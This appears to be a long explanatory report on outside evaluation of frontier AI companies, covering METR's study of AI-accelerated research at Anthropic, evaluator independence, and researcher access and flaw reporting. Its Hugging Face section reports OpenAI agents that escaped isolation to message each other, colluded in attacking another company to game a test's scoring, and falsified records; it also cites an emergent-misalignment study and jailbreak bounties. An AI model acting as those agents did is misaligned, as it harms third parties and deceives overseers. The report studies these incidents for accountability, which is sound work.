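On the same day, METR published its separate study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Despite Anthropic's heavy redactions, METR could outline the evidence it had used. Over about eleven weeks, it received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about fifteen key employees.

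METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence was an index combining scores on many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, and thought that most of the current acceleration probably came from AI itself.

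This does not directly contradict what Anthropic wrote in August, because Anthropic compared its research with and without AI in mid-July, while METR compared the rate of improvement in October with that of an earlier period. METR's finding that the August report understated the acceleration came from its separate review.

Thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. That argument no longer worked once the unreleased internal models were included. The estimate also rose, from about 1.7 times in a recent system card to about 1.9. Thezvi was surprised that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, which suggests that the inside evidence changed some minds.

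The findings have several weaknesses apart from the redactions. Progress may be slower on messier work than on "well-specified" tasks, which are those a computer or a language model can grade. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews avoided particularly sensitive topics. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within a year, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information. It might have told the public something different if it had stopped a few weeks earlier.

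Some of the evidence also came from the kind of survey that METR had criticised in May. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR cautioned that such answers were hard to interpret. A twelvefold gain in productivity alongside a twofold gain in progress suggests that staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or that it helps mostly with work that wasn't limiting progress. Unlike in May, METR could check the survey against benchmark scores.

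The study may have consequences under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models, which include a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR read the study and thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish did not say whether he agreed. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy, along with new steps on safety and security.

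### The Hugging Face investigation

In July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to join an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents had done and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

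Hugging Face had already done a forensic analysis and counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, but it could see only what the agents had done to its systems. OpenAI had the agents' raw reasoning. It gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts containing this reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

Investigators found from the agents' reasoning that the agents had broken in mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Early reports, including OpenAI's, had said that they did it to steal the answers to the test. Many of the agents already believed, often correctly, that their tasks were impossible, and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They recognised that the attack was outside their instructions and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group. Of 533 agents already active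 in the group when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

This is useful for preventing another attack, because securing the answers better would do little to stop agents that will attack another company's computers to find out how someone is marking their work. It might have been enough if the agents had only been trying to get the answers.

#### Six days and three visits

OpenAI originally invited the investigators for two days at the end of July. It had selected about 285 transcripts for that visit by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators wrote a first report and raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. When they then pointed out that their evidence was incomplete, OpenAI invited them for two more days and supplied a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main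 message board.

If the work had ended on schedule, the investigators would have seen less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually used. They would also have learned more about the break-in than about what led up to it. The later visits corrected some basic misunderstandings. For example, a recurring name in the messages had looked like a label for one phase of a project, but it belonged to an agent that was assigning work to hundreds of others.

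The investigators spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers and described the company as very forthcoming. OpenAI also deserves credit for extending the visits. But the investigators had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not retrieve it from the company's systems themselves. They also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.

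#### Gaps in the evidence

The investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Most transcripts had small pieces missing, and some agents had communicated elsewhere. Agents had also deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of their transcripts. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they acknowledged that they could have missed more skilful ones.

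The investigators also had too much to read, since a single transcript could run to many millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. They had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, and checked what they could. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

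Another problem was that the model used to analyse the transcripts, GPT-5.6 Sol, also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Its analyses often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript, and one failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but said they might not have noticed if it had. More access would not have solved this, but more time or a model with no connection to the incident would have helped.

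#### What the investigators could not ask

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled ones METR had suggested for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and cooperated, and whether they hid what they were doing.

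Everything else was out of scope, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate. The investigators also did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI says that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July.

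The resulting account describes the agents' behaviour in detail but contains little about OpenAI's. A regulator or customer might well want to know why the company took so long to recognise its own models' work, but the investigators had no mandate to find out.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from what the investigators published, except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model had been trained and used. Separately, the investigators made edits after receiving OpenAI's feedback.

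#### Was it independent?

Critics argued that no investigation on these terms could be truly independent, because METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents. They also said OpenAI got the good publicity of an outside inquiry without the scrutiny. A reader had similarly commented on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

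Wijk and colleagues had acknowledged this pressure in their report, but stood by their conclusions on the questions in scope. They also thought OpenAI had set a strong precedent by bringing them in while its own investigation was still under way and by sharing more data when they asked.

The critics have a stronger case about the investigation's scope than about its findings. The published report describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents knowingly joining an attack and some of them falsifying their records, which a company would not want to publicize. Under OpenAI's terms, the investigators could find fault with the models but had no way to find out whether anyone at OpenAI was to blame.

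### What evidence from training could add

The investigators could read the agents' reasoning but could not find out why the agents reasoned that way. One researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents took orders from other agents they had just encountered. The investigators could not test this explanation because examining the training was out of scope.

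METR had published a proposal for more thorough investigations on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. It wanted companies to keep systematic records of incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's remedies would address the cause. The Decoder describes the access METR thought this would require, which was considerably more than the Hugging Face investigators got.

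| What METR proposed | What the Hugging Face investigators had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the incident happened | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Out of scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data | Out of scope |

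Evaluators with access to the training data could help test the researcher's explanation. They could use a language model to search for episodes in which agents had helped each other cheat, and count how often the agents were rewarded for it. If this happened often, OpenAI could train another copy of the model without those episodes and give it the same test. If the new copy refused to join an attack, that would be good evidence that the episodes caused the behavior and that removing them prevents it. If it still joined, OpenAI would need to look for another cause.

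This would be slow and expensive. METR accepted that a full investigation might take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. It described retraining as an extra step for even more thorough work. The Hugging Face investigation was the quicker kind, and a longer one could still follow if OpenAI allowed it.

Evaluators who can see training might also catch a problem before it causes harm. Agents were using unauthorised message boards in training about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Someone reading the training transcripts might have seen this, but an outsider testing only finished models would have had little chance of doing so.

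OpenAI's pilots with METR and Apollo should provide some of this evidence, because both examine training itself instead of waiting for an incident.

Anthropic's hacking incidents raise the same question about causes. In a letter to Congress, the company described them as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from the letter, and Dario Amodei has agreed that it could have handled the matter better, according to thezvi. An investigator could test the original claim by reading the models' reasoning and checking whether training had rewarded similar behaviour. The Indian Express noted in November that METR has been looking into this year's hacking incidents, but METR had listed no report on Anthropic's by 5 November.

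## How independent can an evaluator be of the company it examines?

METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it needs Anthropic's consent for its work there, and it gets free use of AI companies' models. An evaluator can depend on a company for payment, selection, future access or other business, and can have personal or professional ties to the people who work there. Removing one of these dependencies or ties does little to reduce the others.

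### How dependence can change a finding

Suppose an evaluator samples twenty alarms from a company's monitoring system and learns that nobody investigated three of them. She has to decide whether to call this a serious failure or a minor early problem with a new system, and an honest person could defend either answer.

If the company pays the evaluator's employer, a milder description of a finding keeps a client happy, and she may be slightly more easily persuaded that it is right. The company's choice of evaluator can matter even if she is unbiased. Honest firms differ in how strict they are, and a company that hires the most lenient one will get a milder report.

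If an evaluator hopes to return next year, when the models will be more dangerous, softening a sentence now to get better access later can feel like the responsible choice. If her firm has other business with the company, a harsh report could lose sales for colleagues she has never met. And if she eats lunch with the engineer who runs the monitor, she will hear a sympathetic account of those three alarms before she writes anything.

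People under this kind of influence may sincerely believe what they write, so a promise to be objective is a weak safeguard. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) asked volunteers, some on the buyer's side and others on the seller's, to value a company that was up for sale. The volunteers' estimates favoured their own side, even when they had a clear incentive to be accurate.

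### METR and David Sacks's criticism

METR gets almost all its funding from donations by foundations, individuals, pooled funds and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, but accepts "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. If a company withdrew these after an unfavorable report, METR would have to pay for tokens or do less testing.

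According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR disclosed in one report that its free use of models and its work with non-public models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it works from a research centre it shares with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with AI company employees. METR recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that balances the skills a project needs against potential bias.

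David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. According to AFP, METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, which addresses payment but not the ties Sacks objected to.

Some of METR's staff and supporters have ties to Anthropic. Its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Its supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. They also include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that bought Anthropic shares in 2024. Still, Tallinn has spent years paying for research into the dangers of AI, so his shares are weak evidence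 of what he would like METR to find.

METR's published work is better evidence of its independence. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish criticism as pointed as that in METR's May and November reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. But METR may also have made milder choices that readers can't see, and it has admitted that fear of putting companies off affected its drafting.

Personal ties can also help an evaluation, because people share more with someone they trust. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak believed that OpenAI had fired them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to engage with third parties. An evaluator with no friends at the company would find it especially hard to learn anything from staff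 who are afraid to talk.

### Faculty and Goodfire

Anthropic said it was paying Faculty directly because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Faculty's parent, Accenture, has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so these fees can hardly matter to Accenture as a whole, though they could matter a great deal to Faculty.

The bigger problem is Accenture's other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large organisations adopt Claude. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model. A public finding that Claude was unsafe would make these employees' jobs harder, and the evaluators would know this without being told. NPR noted that neither company mentioned the potential conflict in its press release about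 the evaluation work.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic set out its own requirements for evaluators in October, including that they hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Faculty could meet these requirements only if "dependence" is read narrowly.

Goodfire sells interpretability tools for profit, so OpenAI is a potential customer whatever the terms of the pilot. Goodfire would also be assessing its own work if it later had to judge the safety of training runs it had helped OpenAI debug. In July, Apollo Research had doubts about selling assessments to developers as debugging help. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Apollo argued that outsiders are most needed in the cases developers have least reason to examine.

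Goodfire, which OpenAI has let in, also has a tie to OpenAI's closest rival. Anthropic took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. That could make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI, or more anxious not to seem harsh.

METR, Faculty and Goodfire have different financial arrangements, but the company chose all three and decides whether they come back.

### What the open letter asked for

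On the day Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, was among those who signed. The letter set these minimum conditions for an evaluating organisation:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern it.
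- It should not have other significant commercial business with them.
- It should not accept any payment or other reward that depends on what it finds.

METR appears to meet all of these rules, unless free tokens count as a reward that a company could withdraw after a bad report. Accenture plainly breaks the rule on other business, because it has a joint business group with Anthropic. Whether Goodfire meets the rules depends on how much it sells to frontier companies and whether a minority shareholding counts as ownership.

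The conditions are sensible but quite weak, because a company can satisfy them while choosing its evaluator, paying it a fixed fee and deciding each year whether to renew the contract. Although the fee doesn't formally depend on the findings, it may in practice, as it did for pollution auditors in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have an environmental audit every year. Under the old system, each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its air and water pollution and reported the results to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

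Their sample was 473 plants in the areas around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed several things at once:

- Plants could no longer choose their auditors, because the researchers assigned them at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
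- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants soon after the auditors and took the same measurements again. The researchers called these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those from the backchecks.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. For particulate matter (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful at the plants that had not hired them, so dishonest auditors alone don't explain the old system's false reports.

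Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with how much plants normally differ. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for its audits.

This is unusually good evidence that choosing and paying one's own auditor can corrupt an audit. It applies most directly to Faculty, which Anthropic both chose and pays, and less to METR, which Anthropic chose but doesn't pay. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so we can't tell which helped most. For example, central payment might have achieved little without random assignment.

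AI evaluations also can't be checked the way the experiment checked pollution audits. The researchers knew who had misreported because a second person could repeat the measurement with the same instrument, but no instrument measures whether the risk from a model is "low". Plants also had reason to fear an honest audit because the regulator could fine them or shut them down, whereas an AI company may face only bad publicity.

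### Bank examiners

Anthropic still uses the comparison with banking that Amodei made in September. It argues that a large bank knows more about its risks than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside to catch dangerous risk-taking early. Clubic reported that Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect. The comparison supports placing evaluators inside a company, but it doesn't apply to how they are chosen or whether they keep their access, since banks can't refuse their examiners.

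Even examiners with that protection have missed serious problems. In 2012 traders in one office of JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on complex bets on company debt. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main federal regulator of national banks, had about 65 examiners stationed at the bank. A Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the bank had omitted data on the trades from its reports to the examiners, and that the examiners had not followed up on warning signs such as breaches of risk limits.

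An embedded AI evaluator could fail in the same way if she relies on what the company chooses to show her. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) tried to account for this risk in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which sets out four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The lowest level comes from a time-limited audit, and the highest from continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

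Bank examiners can also come to think like the bank they examine, although it doesn't employ them. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and hesitated to speak up, and one interviewee reported seeing "capture" set in within three weeks. Working among Anthropic's staff makes the METR team's job possible, but it exposes the team to the kind of influence Beim described.

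### Boeing's delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets some Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. Safety improved steadily during decades of this kind of delegation. These employees know the aircraft far better than the FAA's own staff could, but Boeing pays their salaries.

This arrangement was in place when Boeing developed the 737 MAX. Its flight-control software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development without key FAA officials knowing. A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had sometimes failed to pass on safety concerns. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had encountered undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen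 if they reported it.

METR's evaluators are much more independent. They don't work for Anthropic, can publish without the company's approval and have another employer to go back to. The Boeing case more closely resembles an AI company's internal risk team, and shows why outsiders should check that team's claims. It also matters for any government that might rely on embedded evaluators, because the FAA had delegated so much of the work that it struggled to judge it.

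### Which remedies would work?

Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, has suggested that companies pay into a common pool, or that "auditees can pay but not select". AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts free credits for using models from six of the companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. According to MINT Research, Brundage warned that without an explicit policy the field could gradually come to take money from the companies it audits and apply weak standards, as he thinks financial auditing did.

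A funding pool would stop one company from cutting off money to an evaluator that had annoyed it. It would not help much if the companies ran the pool together, because they might all prefer lenient evaluators. And if each company could still choose whom to admit, strict evaluators might be well funded but unable to get into any company.

Brundage's rule against selection deals with this, and the Gujarat results support it. AI evaluators aren't interchangeable, though. Any competent auditor in Gujarat could measure smoke, but SecureBio studies biological threats and Apollo studies deception, and a lottery might assign either to the other's job. An independent body could match evaluators to questions instead. Companies would probably want a veto to keep out people who might carry secrets to a rival. Letting them object to a named person for a stated security reason seems fair, but an unlimited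 veto would give the choice of evaluator back to the company.

Rotation weakens personal ties, and there is good evidence that the choice of examiner affects the result. Many American banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared the ratings both gave the same banks under the same rules, and found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. It found no sign that hopes of a job in banking explained the difference. State examiners seemed instead to give more weight to the local economy, and had fewer resources.

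But when evaluators rotate, the knowledge they have built up is lost. The Hugging Face investigators needed several visits to correct basic misunderstandings, and a new team each year would make similar mistakes. It would be better to keep the same organisation and change the team's leader every few years, as American regulators do at large banks.

Cooling-off periods address the risk that evaluators will favour a company because they hope to work there. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before they can work for a bank they have recently overseen. A contract could easily impose a similar rule on embedded evaluators. Making recent employees of AI companies wait before becoming evaluators would have a much greater downside, because it might exclude some of the few people who know where to look for problems. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told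 NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess.

Companies could adopt repeat checks sooner than any other remedy. A second team would take a random sample of the evidence, say fifty transcripts or twenty alarms, and reach its own conclusions before seeing those of the first team. It could catch miscounts, missed incidents and overly generous descriptions, though it couldn't prove that an overall risk rating was right. The first team would also work more carefully if it knew its work might be checked. The company would have to give the second team the same access as the first, which it can currently refuse to do.

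### Staff and money

Most of these remedies need more evaluators than exist. Andrew Freedman, who leads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed outside verifiers, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR, one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and more than a tenth of them are on its team at Anthropic. The AI companies employ thousands of people. According to a Fortune commentary (2026) on a bill to create such verifiers, most expertise in frontier AI safety is also inside those companies.

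Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the METR team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. Six people are too few to cover the whole company, but they can still answer a narrow question well. At JPMorgan, one regulator alone had more than ten times as many resident examiners. A less encouraging precedent is the FAA office that oversaw Boeing's delegated certification, which had about 45 people for a Boeing operation of about 1,500.

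An industry can become more reckless when it has too few examiners. In 1983, an American regulator of savings banks moved a district office from Little Rock to Dallas and lost much of the office's staff. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that the savings banks the office oversaw then took more risks, and that more of them failed at great cost.

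Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before release and got four, according to NPR. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. An evaluator that turns down a short test may get no access at all, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power".

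Evaluators are at least getting more funding. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, has grown from eight employees to about thirty this year and announced $40 million in new funding.

Anthropic and Accenture, however, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in their joint effort over five years, or about $200 million a year each. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the money as for AI safety in general, so evaluation may get only part of it. Even a modest share would make Faculty one of the best-funded evaluators, though it has a commercial conflict that METR does not.

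## What do independent researchers add, and what access do they have?

Independent researchers work at universities, charities, broadcasters and small research groups. They find problems that METR's six people at Anthropic would probably never look for. Outsiders can often repeat these researchers' experiments, but they can't repeat an evaluation that relies on a company's private records.

### Problems that only appear in use

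In 2025 journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and graded about 3,000 answers. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious problems with sources in 31%. The journalists may have graded strictly, since assistants compete with broadcasters for an audience. Still, no AI evaluator has the staff for this work, which needed people who knew the story and could read the answer in languages such as Lithuanian or Georgian.

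Testing a model alone can also give a misleading picture of what happens when people use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people. Participants read descriptions of medical problems and had to say what might be wrong and what to do. Some used one of three AI models, while a control group used any source they liked.

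On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Users often left out details the model needed or missed the right suggestion in its reply. An evaluation of the models alone would have missed these problems.

The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but someone would have to repeat the trial to find out. This is a general weakness of academic work on AI, because a careful study can take so long that companies have replaced the models before it is published.

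Independent researchers sometimes surprise the companies too. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes. The model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time to a selection of questions unrelated to code, claiming, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The researchers also found the effect in open-weight models, so other people could check it without OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI's own staff later reproduced it and looked for the cause.

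Outsiders are also free to compare companies, which METR tried not to do in its Frontier Risk Report. According to MINT Research, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, before releasing Llama 4. A company that does this can publish only its best score, and readers of the ranking won't know about the others.

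### Public models, open weights and free credits

Anyone can test a public model for the price of using it, but only with all its safeguards in place. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that these safeguards can hide how capable the model is. Limits on the number of requests may also leave a study with too few answers for a firm conclusion. When a request fails, researchers often can't tell whether a filter blocked it or the model refused. The company may change or withdraw the model before the study is finished.

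Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. Their developers publish the weights, so researchers can download a model, examine its internals and retrain it, and no company can revoke their access. But a finding may not carry over to another company's closed model, which has different training and filters.

OpenAI and Anthropic both run researcher access programmes. OpenAI's has offered up to $1,000 of credit, usable over a year, for research on using AI responsibly and reducing its risks. Anthropic's has offered credit for work on AI safety and alignment. Applicants describe a project and the company decides whom to support. The credit pays for models that are already on sale, so the programmes help researchers who are short of money but give them no more access than paying customers have. Researchers on these programmes can generally publish what they like if their tests stayed within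 the company's terms of use. The next part explains why that condition is significant.

Researchers have long complained about who gets access. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances, and that applicants without connections might never get a reply. The evidence was informal, based on the team's own experience and that of their colleagues, but a company with no duty to answer applications can easily neglect them.

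For the most dangerous subjects, OpenAI selects testers from applicants and pays them for results. In 2026 it doubled the top reward in its biology programme to $50,000, for a "universal jailbreak" of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6, meaning a technique that gets round a model's safeguards on a whole set of forbidden questions. In an earlier round, for GPT-5, OpenAI required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering what they found. Such programmes are a good way to find and fix weaknesses, but they don't tell the public how many were found.

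### How much have restricted releases shut out?

Outsiders now miss much of what matters about the strongest models, because companies use them internally before releasing them, or without releasing them. No university could have tested the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, or the internal models that helped METR measure the acceleration at Anthropic.

Once a company releases a model, its filters restrict research on biological weapons and hacking more than research on most other subjects. A biologist who wants to know whether the model would help someone make a pathogen has to get past the filters or persuade the company to switch them off, whereas a historian can study the model's account of the Second World War without anyone's permission.

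Nobody appears to have counted the studies that researchers have abandoned for these reasons, so the amount of lost work is hard to estimate. The loss is probably small in education, medicine and news, where researchers want to test the products people use. It is close to total for research on how unreleased models behave, and the case for embedded evaluators is strongest there.

### The safe-harbour proposal

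A researcher who wants to know whether a model will help with a crime usually has to ask it to, which may break the terms of use. Longpre and colleagues reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. In response, other researchers waited for someone else to go first, chose milder subjects or shared results only with people they knew.

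The paper proposed a legal safe harbour, in which companies would promise not to sue people for good-faith research, and a technical one, in which they would promise not to suspend those people's accounts or otherwise block them for it. In return, researchers would have to follow the company's rules for reporting flaws, protect users' privacy and avoid doing harm. ReadWrite reported in March 2024 that more than 200 people had signed an open letter in support.

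The fear of legal action had some basis. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a summary by some of the same researchers, names two American laws that companies could use: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is the main federal law against hacking, and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that restricts breaking digital locks. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking.

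Criminals could also claim to be researchers, so the proposed protection would cover only people who had kept to the rules, which a court could decide afterwards. That works well enough for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, because a company has to decide within minutes whether to block someone, and a person who has extracted instructions for a weapon still has them whatever a court decides later. The paper's other suggestion is better suited to this problem. Companies could let trusted universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers in advance, or at least offer a fair appeal against a suspension.

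Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI saw an early draft and extended its existing protection for security research to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed stress tests of its models but made no explicit legal promise. At that time, Meta and Anthropic kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a security researcher had acted in good faith, which gave the researcher little to rely on. A year later, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) still knew of no major developer that offered comprehensive protection (*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, 2025).

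In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for security researchers, published standard wording that organisations can use to authorise and protect good-faith testing of AI (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reported that the wording builds on a Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security research. Adoption is voluntary, so the wording protects researchers only when they test the systems of organisations that use it.

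### Where to report a flaw

Protecting researchers from lawsuits doesn't help much if nobody at the company reads their reports. In 2025 more than 30 researchers proposed a system for reporting AI flaws, similar to the existing one for software. MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* quotes Shayne Longpre, who led the work, describing the existing situation as "a little bit of the Wild West". People either emailed the company and heard nothing more, or posted the flaw on social media to embarrass it.

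Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) sets out the three parts of the proposal. Researchers would use a standard report form, companies would give them the legal and technical protection described above, and a new coordination centre would pass reports to every company affected. The centre matters because a flaw in one company's model often affects other companies' models too, and telling only the first company leaves the rest exposed.

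OpenAI came closer to the software industry's older practice of paying for reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it had rewarded 409 security vulnerabilities since April 2023 when, on 26 March 2026, it launched a separate scheme for safety problems. The new scheme accepts reports of serious abuse and safety risks that would not count as security vulnerabilities, such as an agent that an attacker tricks into handing over private data. General jailbreaks are out of scope, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, although OpenAI may pay for other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear fix.

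OpenAI is more open than most AI vendors. Piao, Li and Woods, in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. An earlier version, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), sorted the same number of companies by their attitude to AI flaws. Only 46 had tried to clarify what they would accept, 115 had published nothing on the subject, and 103 were restrictive. Policies usually covered stolen data and copied models but often excluded jailbreaks and false answers. The sample includes many firms much smaller than OpenAI or Google, so it describes the whole market better than it describes frontier developers.

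Longpre, Zhu and colleagues have since built part of the system they proposed in 2025. Before designing it, they compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) explains how it works. A user fills in six required fields, plus up to 30 more where relevant, and the site produces a single report for all the developers, databases and security bodies concerned. Without it, a conscientious researcher might spend a day or more reporting the same flaw to a dozen organisations.

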